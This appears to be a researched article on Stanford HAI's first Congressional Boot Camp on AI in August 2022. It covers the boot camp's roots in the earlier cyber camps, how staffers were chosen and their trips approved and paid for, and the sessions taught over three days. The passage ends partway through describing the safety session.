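# Stanford HAI's First Congressional Boot Camp on AI, August 2022

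## Why Stanford created a boot camp on AI for Congress

The Stanford HAI Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence is a three-day course for congressional staffers, who advise members and committees of Congress on policy and draft their legislation. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), a research and policy institute, first taught it on August 8–10, 2022, to about two dozen staffers from both parties and both chambers. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later, so the course predates the rush of public interest that followed. Stanford had by then been teaching congressional staffers for eight years, mostly about cybersecurity, and the AI course kept much of the earlier format and one of its organisers.

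### Staffers and technical subjects

Members of Congress vote on every subject that reaches the floor but can know only a few well, so staff do much of the technical reading. In the course booklet, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), HAI's co-directors, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy, wrote that staff advise members, develop policy initiatives and move legislation to its next step.

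Staffers in a member's personal office tend to cover many subjects at once. Patricia Clarke, a 2022 participant, handled technology, defence, foreign affairs, the judiciary and education for Representative Anthony Gonzalez. Jake Parker, an adviser to Senator Bill Cassidy, dealt with cybersecurity and data privacy alongside flood insurance and Social Security. Committee staff can specialise more. Jennifer Epperson, a senior counsel on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, worked on broadband, radio spectrum and the accountability of social media companies.

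In *Capitol Hill staffers learn what really happens when there's a data breach*, CyberScoop reported that legislators were relying on a generation of young aides who were comfortable with cybersecurity. But Russell Wald, who led HAI's policy team, told VentureBeat in 2023 that the gap in staffers' knowledge of AI was still "fairly significant", and that even well-informed staffers had trouble because the field kept changing.

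### The cyber boot camps, 2014 to 2019

Wald traced the idea of a boot camp to a remark from Capitol Hill. In the same interview, he said someone on the Intelligence Committee had told one of his colleagues that Stanford would do the nation a service if it could move staff "from a three to a five" on a ten-point scale of general knowledge about cybersecurity. Wald was recalling the remark second-hand, nine years later, and did not say which chamber's committee he meant. His account fits what Amy Zegart, another of the organisers, said in 2017, that many staffers had told Stanford they needed this kind of help. The goal in the remark was modest. Someone at a five knows enough to ask an expert a sensible question, and a three-day course might plausibly get staff to that level.

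Zegart, a specialist in US intelligence, was then co-director of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) and a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a public-policy research centre on campus. She convened the first Congressional Cyber Boot Camp in August 2014 with Herb Lin, a cybersecurity expert who was about to join Stanford from the National Research Council. They wanted the camp to benefit the university as well as Congress. In their welcome letter, quoted by the Hoover Institution (2014), they wrote that experts agreed that cyberspace was important but agreed on little about strategy or theory. They saw these gaps as a chance for Stanford to play an early and significant part. Zegart listed her goals in CISAC's *Inaugural cyber boot camp brings congressional staffers to Silicon Valley*: better research across disciplines, a standing council of officials,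 scholars and industry, and more teaching for students and policymakers.

The format hardly changed from one camp to the next. Staffers flew to California, heard lectures and panels for three days, acted out a crisis, and visited a company or laboratory. The Hoover Institution's 2015 timetable has ten numbered sessions, on subjects including the attacker's mindset, civil liberties and car security, with morning debriefs and a final dinner where the organisers asked for feedback. HAI kept the debriefs and the feedback dinner in 2022. The early camps were by invitation only, and Stanford covered economy airfare and meals, according to the Hoover Institution's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2015).

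In the 2014 role-play, staffers posed as officials from the White House and several departments, and as people from private companies. In 2015 they played employees of a technology company after a major breach, and executives from Intel, Uber and Palo Alto Networks questioned them as its board, according to Stanford News' *Cybersecurity boot camp draws congressional staffers to Stanford* (2015). The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Exploring cybersecurity, Capitol Hill-style* describes the 2017 exercise, in which they played executives of a fictitious company called Frizzle. In 2019 they ran a hospital whose data an attacker was holding to ransom, and had to decide whether to pay. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Senior Congressional Staff Visit Stanford* (2019), one participant said that as a policy person they were wholly against paying, but in the hospital role they had to be for it.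 Lin was struck by how staffers reacted when they had to answer urgent questions from a board, since their usual job is to ask them.

Stanford's centres reported attendance for the first three camps when they were held. The 2019 attendance figure comes from a later article by Stanford HAI (2023).

| Camp | Staffers | Hosts and sponsors | Visit | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 18–20, 2014 | Two dozen | Hoover Institution, CISAC | Google X | CISAC |
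| August 17–19, 2015 | 30 | CISAC, Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, Hoover Institution, Stanford Cyber Initiative | Facebook headquarters | Stanford News |
| August 14–16, 2017 | Almost three dozen | The same four, with the Stuart Family Congressional Fellowship Program | Tesla factory | Freeman Spogli Institute |
| Late August 2019 | 24 | Hoover Institution, Stanford Cyber Policy Center, HAI | Center for Automotive Research at Stanford | Stanford Cyber Policy Center |

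By 2017 the camp had a waiting list, and its organisers were citing results. Zegart said that a lawyer on Senator John McCain's staff had attended an earlier camp, and that McCain then visited Stanford and consulted its experts on cybersecurity. Lin said that former participants regularly called him for advice on legislation, and that the camp had led to his seat on a presidential commission on cybersecurity. The organisers' own accounts are decent evidence that the camps built contacts between Stanford and Congress, but much weaker evidence of what staffers learned or whether the camps improved any bill.

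In 2014 both Hoover and CISAC named only Zegart and Lin as organisers, but in its 2022 booklet HAI thanked Zegart, Lin and Wald as the founders. The two versions are compatible. According to a Stanford Law School biography, Wald was Hoover's programme manager for national security affairs, running the cyber boot camp among other projects, and also a special assistant to Zegart. In 2015 staffers sent their enquiries to him. It seems that the two scholars convened the camp and Wald did much of the work of running it. He handled Hoover's government relations from 2016 to 2020 and then moved to HAI, where he was the first director of policy, according to the Milken Institute's *Russell Wald*.

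### How AI came in

HAI held its launch event in March 2019. By that August it was a co-sponsor of the boot camp, which had been renamed the Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Boot Camp. Lin led it with Andrew Grotto, a former White House director of cybersecurity policy.

Security still took up much of the programme. In addition to the ransomware exercise, the head of the security company FireEye gave a briefing on current threats, and staffers tried to break into webcams in a laboratory session. But AI now had its own session, in which the computer scientist Emma Brunskill explained how a system can pick up bias from unbalanced data. Li described hospital sensors that could remind staff to wash their hands, and urged the staffers to remove obstacles for researchers and entrepreneurs. The keynote dinner, attended by 150 guests, was also about AI. Etchemendy said there that his main worry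 was inequality, with more of the money going to the owners of the machines. When asked about regulation, Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, replied that nobody could have proved in advance that electricity was harmless either.

No camp followed in 2020 or 2021. HAI's later figures support this, since it counted 76 participants in all by August 2023, 24 of them in 2019 and 28 in 2023, which leaves 24, or one cohort, for 2022. The pandemic probably explains the gap, but this is an inference, because HAI did not explain the missing years in its accounts of the programme from 2022 and 2023. The camps had been two years apart since 2015, so the next would have been due in 2021. Stanford HAI (2021) reported virtual events and seminars in its annual report for 2020, and the directors were still celebrating the return of people to campus in Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2023). The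 boot camp also could not easily have moved online or to Washington. Wald has said he would not hold it even in Washington, because daily life intervenes there and people who board a plane have committed themselves.

HAI's capacity to run such a course alone had also grown. Its 2020 accounts show $153,212 for policy programmes and the dissemination of research, about 1.6 percent of spending. By the summer of 2022, Wald had a research manager, a programme manager and a coordinator. Over the academic year, the team published five policy briefs and three guides to legislation, including one on the European Union's AI Act, and HAI dealt with more than 30 federal agencies, congressional offices and foreign governments. The team also had its own cause, a proposed National AI Research Resource that would provide a public supply of computing power and data for researchers. It held events to promote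 the idea, and Wald had co-written a blueprint for it.

The Stanford HAI team already knew Congress. Stanford HAI lists the offices of ten senators and representatives among those that the team and Stanford faculty briefed in Washington that year. Of these, the offices of Cory Booker, Martin Heinrich, Alex Padilla and Jay Obernolte also had a staffer in the boot camp.

### Three founding dates

Stanford HAI has given different dates for the start of the boot camp. In *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022), an article published two days after the 2022 course, it called the event "inaugural" and described it as Stanford's first congressional boot camp solely on AI. A year later, HAI wrote that it had launched the boot camp in 2019. In the 2022 booklet, the directors counted Stanford's boot camps for Congress from 2014.

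The starting date depends on which boot camp is meant. Stanford held its first boot camp for Congress in 2014, on cybersecurity, under Hoover and CISAC. It added AI to the title and the teaching in 2019, with HAI as one of three co-sponsors. HAI began running its own course, devoted entirely to AI, in 2022. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* also uses 2022 as the starting date, and takes its attendance figures from House and Senate travel disclosures.

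Of the three possible founding dates for HAI's programme, 2019 is the weakest, because a photo caption in HAI's own 2022 booklet credits that year's camp to the Hoover Institution. HAI noted in 2023 that a first-year participant had since joined President Biden's cabinet. Wald told VentureBeat that the participant had come from the Ways and Means Committee and was now the US Trade Representative, presumably Katherine Tai. She attended the joint course on cybersecurity and AI, three years before the camp that HAI called inaugural.

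The same confusion probably led Stanford HAI to mistakenly describe the 2022 group, which it put at 25 people, as the largest delegation to have come to campus. The group was larger than the 2019 delegation of 24, but smaller than those of 2015, which had 30, and 2017, which had almost three dozen.

### The reasons HAI gave in 2022

Li and Etchemendy made the case for the course in a message at the front of the booklet. It opens with the grand claim that the "Age of AI" will have more profound effects than any earlier transformation. Their practical argument is that Congress regulates AI through legislation and oversight, members depend on staff for both, and staff cannot keep up with the research. The directors wrote that the top AI conferences publish more than 71,000 papers a year, which is about 195 a day. They gave no source for the figure, and it proves less than it seems to, because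 specialists don't read that many papers either but have a sense of which few matter. The directors offered the course as a way for staffers to develop that sense and separate "the signal from the noise".

On its web page for the event, Stanford HAI (2022) said the purpose was to equip staffers to think critically about regulating and governing AI. Staffers at the 2015 cyber boot camp had been promised a conceptual framework for today's threats so that they could better anticipate tomorrow's problems. Daniel Zhang of HAI's policy team expressed a similar hope in 2023, that participants would leave with a conceptual framework for today's emerging technology and be better able to anticipate tomorrow's challenges. In Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Li, Wald and James Landay, by then HAI's director, recalled starting the programme with a sense of urgency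 because policymakers needed to act quickly as well as thoughtfully. In 2022 HAI had emphasised understanding and said little about speed.

In 2023, Wald gave another reason that helps to explain why AI needed its own course rather than a larger share of the cyber camp. He said AI was spreading beyond the science and technology committees into health care, labour and much else, and lawmakers who were not technologists would still have to take part. The cyber camps had recruited heavily from committees such as Intelligence, Homeland Security and Judiciary. By Wald's reasoning, an AI course also had to reach aides who handled hospitals, schools or banks and had never thought of technology as their subject.

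## How the staffers were chosen, approved and paid for

A House staffer who takes a free trip on official business must get approval from the House Ethics Committee beforehand and disclose the cost afterwards. The House then publishes the paperwork, which for the 2022 boot camp shows whom HAI invited from the House, what reason it gave and what it spent on each traveller.

### One staffer's trip

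Anna Lenhart, senior technology policy adviser to Representative Lori Trahan, filed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Employee Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2022) with records of the whole process attached. Wald invited her in writing on July 5 and signed the sponsor form the same day. On that form, Stanford, which was paying for the trip, had to state the trip's purpose, the likely costs, the hotel, and the name of every House employee it was inviting.

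Lenhart had until Friday, July 8, to turn in her ethics paperwork, which was short notice. The Ethics Committee requires requests at least 30 days before departure, which for the August 8 flight meant by Saturday, July 9, so HAI had left a margin of one day.

Lenhart had to explain how the trip related to her job, and wrote that she covered technology and innovation policy and had drafted several bills on auditing algorithms. Trahan had to certify that the travel was connected with Lenhart's official duties and would not look like the use of public office for private gain. Both signed on Monday, July 11, 28 days before departure. The committee waives the 30-day rule only in exceptional circumstances, so it seems more likely that they were signing a corrected copy of an earlier request than that the committee made an exception. Rob Hicks, legislative director to Representative Jay Obernolte,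 filed a similar set of papers along with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Primary Trip Sponsor Form*, and the name of one of his files marks it as an updated traveller form from August 3.

The committee approved Lenhart's trip on Friday, August 5, and the flight was at 6:45 the following Monday morning. Its letters to Hicks and at least two others have the same date, so it seems to have approved the House group all at once. HAI must have bought the tickets by then, and would presumably have lost the fares if the committee had refused.

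The travellers flew home on August 11. Stanford then had ten days to give each of them a statement of the actual costs, and they had 15 days from their return to file it with the Clerk of the House. Wald signed Lenhart's statement on August 23, two days late, and Lenhart and Trahan signed the disclosure on August 29, three days late. Hicks met the deadline, filing on August 26, according to LegiStorm's *Robert B.A. Hicks (Rob) trip to Stanford, CA on Aug. 8, 2022*.

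Staffers could stay on in California at their own expense. In its letter to Hicks, the committee noted three such days. ProPublica's *Privately Funded Travel by Ro Khanna (D-Calif.)* lists one of Khanna's aides as away until August 16, five days after the group flight home, presumably also at the aide's own expense.

The Senate staffers were subject to Senate rules. Jake Parker, who worked for Senator Bill Cassidy, filed his disclosure on August 12, the day after the flight home, according to LegiStorm's *Jacob Securi Parker (Jake) trip to Stanford, CA on Aug. 8, 2022*. An aide to Senator Martin Heinrich filed on May 12, 2023, nine months after the trip, according to LegiStorm's *Oliver Riquelme-Beaufort (Oliver Riquelme) trip to Stanford, CA on Aug. 8, 2022*.

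### Why a university could pay for three nights

House Rule 25, clause 5, governs trips that private bodies pay for, and how long such a trip can last depends mainly on who the sponsor is. On the sponsor form that Stanford completed, a sponsor has to put itself in one of three classes:

- an institution of higher education, as the Higher Education Act of 1965 defines it
- a body that neither employs nor retains a registered federal lobbyist or foreign agent
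- a body that does employ or retain one, but is inviting the staffer to a one-day event in whose planning the lobbyist or agent had only a trivial part.

Sponsors in the first two classes can offer trips of several days and nights. A sponsor with lobbyists can normally offer one night's lodging, or two if it explains why the second is necessary. It must also promise that no lobbyist will accompany the travellers on any part of the trip, which universities do not have to promise. A trade association or technology company with a lobbyist on its payroll could not have sponsored a three-day course with three hotel nights.

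Stanford ticked the box for universities, so it did not have to say on the form whether it employed lobbyists, because the exemption applies either way. The House seems to treat a university as an educator whatever else it does in Washington. That rule is sensible enough for most courses, but it involves no check on what any of them teach. Stanford still had to declare that no lobbyist or foreign agent was financing any part of the trip, and Wald had to certify that he was not a registered lobbyist. Lenhart stated that she knew of no lobbyist who had helped to plan or arrange it.

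### Whom HAI invited

The sponsor also has to explain why it is inviting each person. HAI gave the same explanation for all 24 House staffers on its list: they "work on artificial intelligence related policy issues in key personal offices or committees".

This description was loose. One of the 24 was a tax and trade counsel, another was the director of diversity and inclusion for the Financial Services Committee, and a third ran the Congressional Black Caucus, which is neither a personal office nor a committee. AI was hardly the centre of their work, though all three may have dealt with it at some point. They fit better with Wald's later argument that AI was spreading into subjects whose aides did not think of themselves as technology staff.

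In an interview for VentureBeat's *The Stanford University boot camp teaching Congress about AI*, published just before the 2023 course, Wald said that staffers generally have to apply and that HAI looks for a mix by race, gender, party and chamber. He said he didn't want everyone to come from the Senate Intelligence Committee. He also said applications had risen 40 percent from the year before, which implies that people applied in 2022 too. Because he said only that staffers "generally" apply, HAI may have approached some directly. The July 5 letter fits either case, since it only invites the recipient to fill in a participation form.

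How selective HAI was in 2022 is unclear, because neither an application call nor a count of applicants from that year appears to be public. The 40 percent rise doesn't show how many people applied, since it could be from 30 to 42 or from 200 to 280. HAI has since published criteria on its page for the 2026 course, *Congressional Boot Camp on AI*. It asks for mid- to senior-level staff, excludes congressional fellows because the course is for permanent employees, and doesn't allow remote participation. Most of the 2022 group would have met these criteria, but there is no evidence that HAI had written them down by then.

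### How many came

HAI has given three different sizes for the cohort. The booklet has biographies of 26 staffers, 18 from the House and eight from the Senate, and Stanford HAI's *HAI 2023 Annual Report* (2023) also gives the total as 26. Two days after the course, Stanford HAI counted 25. In the Washington Examiner's *Dozens of congressional staffers descend on Stanford for AI boot camp*, Wald spoke of expanding the course from 24 places to 28 for 2023. LegiStorm, which tracks congressional staff and their travel, also lists 24 trips in *Aug. 08-Aug. 11, 2022 group trip to Stanford, CA*.

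Probably 24 staffers made the trip. HAI had to prepare the booklet beforehand, so it would still include a biography of anyone who cancelled late. Matching the biographies to the disclosures, using the approvers of the trips and the travellers named in the House filings, seems to leave two people without a trip: an aide to Representative Sheila Jackson Lee and an adviser on the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. They most likely did not travel.

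LegiStorm and HAI give the same count for 2022, though their counts sometimes differ. For the 2023 course, LegiStorm found 32 staffers and HAI reported 28. The figure of 25 may include someone who attended only part of the course, or it may be a miscount.

HAI invited more people than attended. Six of the 24 House staffers on its list have no biography in the booklet. Three of the six worked in the personal offices of Republicans (Robert Aderholt, Trey Hollingsworth and Chris Stewart), two worked for the Financial Services Committee and one worked for the Intelligence Committee. HAI invited both the Financial Services Committee's chief counsel and its director of diversity and inclusion, but only the director is in the booklet.

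HAI's claim that the 2022 delegation was Stanford's largest is wrong if it covers all of Stanford's camps. The Freeman Spogli Institute reported almost three dozen staffers in 2017, and the 2022 group would have numbered only 32 even if all 24 House invitees had joined the eight Senate aides in the booklet. HAI may have meant only the camps with AI in the title. The 2019 camp drew 24 people, so the claim would then be true if 25 or 26 staffers came in 2022, but 24 would be a tie.

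### Party, office and seniority

Democrats approved 13 of the 24 trips LegiStorm lists, and Republicans approved 11. That is close to even for a course intended to be bipartisan, and the difference may be due to the three invitees from Republican offices who did not attend.

LegiStorm has described these as 13 Democratic and 11 Republican staffers, which goes slightly further than the records do. Each staffer's approver is the member of Congress they work for, so the records show which party a person worked for that August, but not the person's own party. Staffers do not always share their employer's party or keep working for the same party. One of the 2022 participants worked for a Republican and had earlier worked for Mike Honda, a Democrat. Two people from the same committee can also have approvers from different parties, because committees have separate majority and minority staffs. The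 House Science Committee sent two staffers in 2022. Its Democratic chair, Eddie Bernice Johnson, approved one, and Frank Lucas, its senior Republican, approved the other.

The method also fails when the approver belongs to neither party. LegiStorm assigned a party to only 31 of the 32 staffers it counted for 2023. The other probably came from the office of Bernie Sanders, an independent who Wald said was sending someone that year.

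Wald's other aims are harder to check. HAI did not publish a breakdown of the group by race or gender. Eight of the booklet's biographies, or 31 percent, are of Senate staffers, while senators make up 19 percent of Congress, so the Senate was well represented even though the House sent more people.

Of the 26 staffers in the booklet, 13 worked in personal offices, 12 for committees and one for the Congressional Black Caucus. The committee staffers came from 11 committees, seven in the House and four in the Senate. Six of them worked on foreign affairs, intelligence, homeland security or national security, much the same subjects as the cyber camps covered. Only one committee adviser covered health, education and labour, and that person seems not to have travelled. The booklet lists nobody from the Armed Services or Appropriations committees. The generalists in the personal offices provided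 most of the wider reach that Wald wanted.

The group was fairly senior. Judging by their titles, nine of the 26 ran an office, a staff or a policy area, including a chief of staff, a committee staff director and three legislative directors. Most of the others were counsels, advisers or professional committee staff. Only four were legislative assistants, who rank lower but are often the first in their office to read a bill. One participant had worked on Capitol Hill for more than two decades.

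### What a trip cost

HAI estimated on July 5 that each participant would cost $2,430. The final amount depended on when HAI bought that person's ticket. According to a note in the U.S. House of Representatives (2022) filing for Kyle Klein, one of the travellers, HAI bought a block of economy tickets early, then needed more because the cohort outgrew the block. By then the fare had risen by $133.30.

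LegiStorm's *Patricia W. Clarke trip to Stanford, CA on Aug. 8, 2022* lists the earlier fare, and its *Stanton Rabon Johnson trip to Stanford, CA on Aug. 8, 2022* lists the later one. Lenhart also flew on the later fare.

| Item | Estimate | Earlier fare | Later fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return flight, economy | $1,000 | $1,157.95 | $1,291.25 |
| Three hotel nights at $245 | $735 | $735 | $735 |
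| Meals | $495 | $195 | $195 |
| Ground transport | $200 | $115 | $115 |
| Total | $2,430 | $2,202.95 | $2,336.25 |

The flights cost more than HAI had expected, but meals cost $65 a day instead of the $165 it had allowed, so both totals were below the estimate. HAI chose the Sheraton hotel in Palo Alto because it is across from the campus.

LegiStorm's total for the 24 trips is $51,349, or about $2,140 each. That average is slightly below the cost of the cheaper of the two standard trips, so some trips must have cost Stanford a good deal less. Hicks's was one of them, at $2,052.33, with a fare of $1,122.33 and no ground transport. The total covers only Stanford's spending on the staffers' travel, lodging and meals, not the cost of teaching them.

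The individual amounts don't fully agree either. LegiStorm's *Nawaid N. Ladak trip to Stanford, CA on Aug. 8, 2022* lists lodging at $864 and meals at $240, as does Parker's disclosure. The lodging works out at $288 a night, although HAI had put Ladak in the same group as travellers whose lodging cost $735, or $245 a night. If both men stayed at the $245 rate, the group total is too high by $258 for lodging alone.

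## What the staffers were taught in three days

The staffers landed in San Francisco at 9:31 on Monday morning, and their first session began two hours later. Over three days Stanford HAI scheduled almost 19 hours of teaching, counting the keynote dinner but not the debriefs or other meals. It listed 39 speakers and moderators, who considerably outnumbered the staffers.

### The format and the place

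The staffers slept at a hotel in Palo Alto and had their classes on the Stanford campus, some in the Gates Computer Science Building. Most sessions were panels or talks of about an hour. At breakfast on the second and third days, Russell Wald and John Robichaux, HAI's director of education, reviewed the previous day's ideas and took questions. Tina Huang, who managed HAI's policy programmes, led a closing dinner where staffers could suggest improvements. Each participant then received a Stanford certificate of completion, which mainly showed attendance rather than learning, since the agenda included no test.

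HAI dropped the crisis exercise used in the cyber boot camps, and the only hands-on session was a visit to a virtual-reality laboratory. Staffers could question the speakers, but nothing on the agenda required them to make a decision under pressure.

Stanford had to explain its choice of location to the U.S. House of Representatives. On the sponsor form that Sean Misko, an Intelligence Committee staffer, later filed, HAI said the location would allow faculty based in California to take part. Wald later argued that staffers would get called away if the camp were held in Washington. Both reasons are plausible, and with so many speakers living near the campus, it was also simpler to fly two dozen staffers west than to fly the faculty east.

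Wald also didn't ask staffers to write code. He told VentureBeat in 2023 that courses in which people get out their laptops and build a model are "counterproductive" for this audience. He wanted staffers to understand what AI can and cannot do and how it affects society. This seems right for people who draft bills, since an afternoon of programming would teach them little about what a law can require of a developer. But trying out a finished model might have shown them some of its failures first-hand.

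### Monday: the technology, its data and jobs

Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, had an hour to explain the basics. Stanford HAI said he would cover computing power, neural networks, the difference between narrow and general AI, and gradient descent, which trains a neural network by changing its settings in small steps to reduce its errors. He was also to survey computer vision, language processing and several kinds of machine learning. A newcomer could hardly learn more than the vocabulary in an hour, but that was probably the aim, since the later speakers would need the staffers to know it.

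After a session on safety, Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at HAI, spoke on data with James Zou, who develops machine-learning methods for medicine. According to Stanford HAI, King said that companies scrape data from the internet without consent, reuse it endlessly and out of context, and pay nothing to the people who provided it. She suggested society-wide limits on collecting and processing data. She also wanted governance that protects groups as well as individuals, such as data trusts, which manage data on behalf of the people it describes, and duties of loyalty, which oblige companies to act in those people's interest. She also proposed taxing data as an asset to pay for public data infrastructure, and putting labels on AI systems like the nutrition labels on food. This was one of the more useful talks for staffers because Congress could write each proposal into a bill.

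Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, asked why American productivity had slowed over the previous decade even as more companies used AI and automation. He gave two possible explanations. The first is that GDP misses much of the value of the free digital services people spend hours using. The second is that companies need time to reorganise. He estimated that every dollar they spend on technology requires another nine or ten for redesigning the organisation and training workers.

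Brynjolfsson expected AI to change nearly every occupation but fully replace few. He and his colleagues had broken hundreds of jobs down into tasks and had not found one in which machine learning could do every task. His example was radiology, where AI could interpret images but could not discuss treatment with a patient or give a sedative. He predicted that radiologists who used AI would put those who didn't out of business.

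His later research supports the broad claim, with a serious qualification. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job displacement across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The economists' summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), says the gap for young workers had widened since they first reported it in August 2025.

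The 19 percent comes from comparing groups, so it does not mean that AI has eliminated 19 percent of these jobs. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so some of the early decline may have had causes other than generative AI.

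Later data help show a weakness in the 2022 argument. A company can hire fewer people for an occupation even if a machine can't do every task in it. If AI can do much of a beginner's work, the occupation may survive but become harder to enter. HAI's account of the talk doesn't distinguish beginners from experienced workers.

Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani taught the session on foundation models, which developers train on a huge amount of data and then adapt to many uses. Stanford researchers had introduced the term the year before. Liang, who directed Stanford's centre for studying these models, told the staffers that competition was making the field secretive. Scientists had once shared their data and technical advances, but companies now kept the most capable models under private control and did not release the datasets. He compared the models to infrastructure and said that a society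 would not want all its roads in private hands.

Liang was largely right about secrecy. When OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023, it left out the model's size and training data, and gave competition as one reason. But competition has also pushed some developers to share more. Meta has released the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of its models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released those of its R1 model in January 2025. Anyone can download and run these models, but outsiders still cannot inspect all the data used to train them, so the releases address only part of Liang's complaint.

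The teaching ended with a conversation between HAI co-director Fei-Fei Li and James Manyika, a Google executive, about what was coming next. The main example of a shocking advance in HAI's description was a model that could generate realistic images from scratch, which gives a good idea of what seemed new in August 2022.

### Tuesday: security, China, disinformation and industry

The second day began with Amy Zegart, Harold Trinkunas and Brad Boyd discussing how AI would affect American intelligence agencies. Stanford HAI said the agencies faced an "adapt-or-fail moment" and blamed poor public education about intelligence for conspiracy theories and bad policy.

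Andrew Grotto and Riana Pfefferkorn then covered disinformation and deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated images and videos. The booklet's description says deepfakes are made by generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network makes fakes and a second tries to detect them, and each improves in response to the other. It calls the results indistinguishable from reality. That was not generally true in 2022, when many fakes still had visible flaws, but it was a sound warning about where the technology was going.

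For the session on China, HAI paired Oriana Skylar Mastro, who studies the Chinese military, with Graham Webster, who edits translations and analysis of China's digital policy. The learning objectives in Anna Lenhart's filing with the U.S. House of Representatives include the history of relations between the two countries and a comparison of how each innovates. The session description assumes that the United States should keep its technological superiority and addresses only how to do so. That is a policy position, though staffers of both parties probably agreed with it.

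In the afternoon, Marshall Burke and Rayne Sullivan covered AI and the climate. AI might help countries cut emissions and prepare for extreme weather, but training large models uses a lot of energy. An industry panel followed, with Jack Clark of Anthropic, Rachel Gillum of Salesforce, John Hennessy of Alphabet and the ethics adviser Susan Liautaud. They covered how to start, fund and run a technology company, and how to advise one on ethics. One learning objective was to understand how policy affects companies' ability to grow.

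In the day's keynote, held over dinner, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and political scientist Francis Fukuyama discussed democracy. They focused on disinformation and authoritarian governments' use of AI to watch and control their populations.

### Wednesday: schools, the arts, health and government

Dan Schwartz, the dean of Stanford's education school, described six uses of AI in the classroom, according to Stanford HAI:

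- tutoring systems that show a teacher when a student needs help
- tracking systems that identify students at risk of dropping out
- sensors that infer students' emotions from video
- assistive tools, for instance for students with speech disabilities
- systems that match students with tutors on demand
- games in which students teach an AI agent and then see how well it performs.

The second and third of these require a school to watch its students closely, and surveillance was among the problems raised in the session. Other concerns were whether only richer districts would get the tools, who would check the content, and whether AI would sideline teachers. Schwartz wanted the federal government to secure universal broadband and fair access to AI, set data standards, write privacy policies that still allow for large datasets, and fund research on how learners differ.

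In the session on the arts, Michele Elam, a literary scholar, and Kamal Sinclair, who led digital innovation at the Music Center in Los Angeles, were to explain why AI needed closer ties with the humanities. The health panelists were Alyce Adams, Matthew Lungren and Sherri Rose. Stanford HAI described their panel in very hopeful terms, writing of a revolution in human well-being, but it also named three practical problems that Congress can do something about: a shortage of health workers, poor evaluation of medical devices, and uncertainty about who is liable when something goes wrong.

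Daniel Ho, a law professor, spoke over lunch about AI in government. Fewer than 2 percent of AI PhDs go into government, according to the AI Index, a yearly Stanford HAI report that the institute cited in its account of the talk. Lower pay was one reason, but agencies also lacked data infrastructure, computing power and senior support for interesting work. Ho described a doctoral student who gave up on a government career partly because there was no access to even one GPU, the kind of chip most AI research depends on.

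Ho recommended that agencies work with universities. He cited the Veterans Administration, which joined with academic hospitals after the Second World War to treat some 10 million returning soldiers, improving both care and research. He also warned about contractors, citing US Customs and Border Protection, which had given up an iris scanner because the supplier called the technology proprietary and refused to explain its flaws. Ho ran university partnerships with agencies at Stanford, so he knew the subject well but also had a stake in the proposal.

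The last two sessions were only loosely about AI. Anna Lembke, a psychiatrist who treats addiction, gave the closing keynote with King. In the booklet, Stanford HAI said the talk would explain how algorithms in games and online shops encourage compulsive behaviour. But the description Lenhart filed with the U.S. House of Representatives is about compulsive overconsumption of everything from food to video games, and doesn't mention AI. One of its learning objectives is to identify "dopamine fasting" as a way to reset the brain's reward pathways. Staffers then spent 90 minutes trying out virtual and augmented reality at Jeremy Bailenson's Virtual Human Interaction Lab.

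### How the programme changed

Misko's filing with the U.S. House of Representatives includes an earlier syllabus. Lenhart's agenda is nearly identical to the one in the booklet, so HAI must have revised the programme between the two versions.

| Part of the programme | Earlier syllabus | Final agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, safety | Corso | Corso and Kochenderfer |
| Monday, before or during dinner | The future of work, with Brynjolfsson and Christie Ko | New developments in AI, with Li and Manyika |
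| Tuesday, first session | Military uses of AI, with Lin, Boyd and Trinkunas | Intelligence, with Zegart, Boyd and Trinkunas |
| Tuesday, second session | Cybersecurity, with Grotto | Disinformation, with Grotto and Pfefferkorn |
| Tuesday, fourth session | The economics of AI, with Susan Athey (unconfirmed) | Climate, with Burke and Sullivan |

HAI dropped the only session on cybersecurity, the subject for which Stanford had started the boot camps. It kept the speaker, Grotto, but changed his topic to disinformation. HAI also made disinformation the theme of that evening's dinner, so the subject came up twice on Tuesday. The dinner had earlier been planned around American leadership in AI and what might follow if democracies failed to lead. Disinformation may have seemed more urgent because the midterm elections were three months away.

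Economics lost the most time. The earlier syllabus had a 90-minute dinner with Brynjolfsson and an hour with Athey on how companies adopt AI. The final agenda had only 45 minutes with Brynjolfsson. Athey's name had "TBD" beside it, so she may not have been available.

HAI changed the substance of the security session. Originally, Lin, Boyd and Trinkunas were to discuss how AI might alter deterrence and the balance of power, whether a country gains by adopting military AI first, and the prospects for international cooperation. The final description includes none of these questions and is mostly about espionage. HAI also softened its wording on China. It first wrote that the United States had to "regain and maintain" its technological superiority, but in the final version wrote only that it had to maintain it.

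### What "safe and robust AI" meant

Anthony Corso and Mykel Kochenderfer, both from Stanford's aeronautics department, taught the safety session. Kochenderfer's early work had led to ACAS X, a programme to keep aircraft from colliding. Corso was a postdoctoral researcher in Kochenderfer's laboratory and executive director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety. He had written his dissertation on validating autonomous systems whose failure could kill people.

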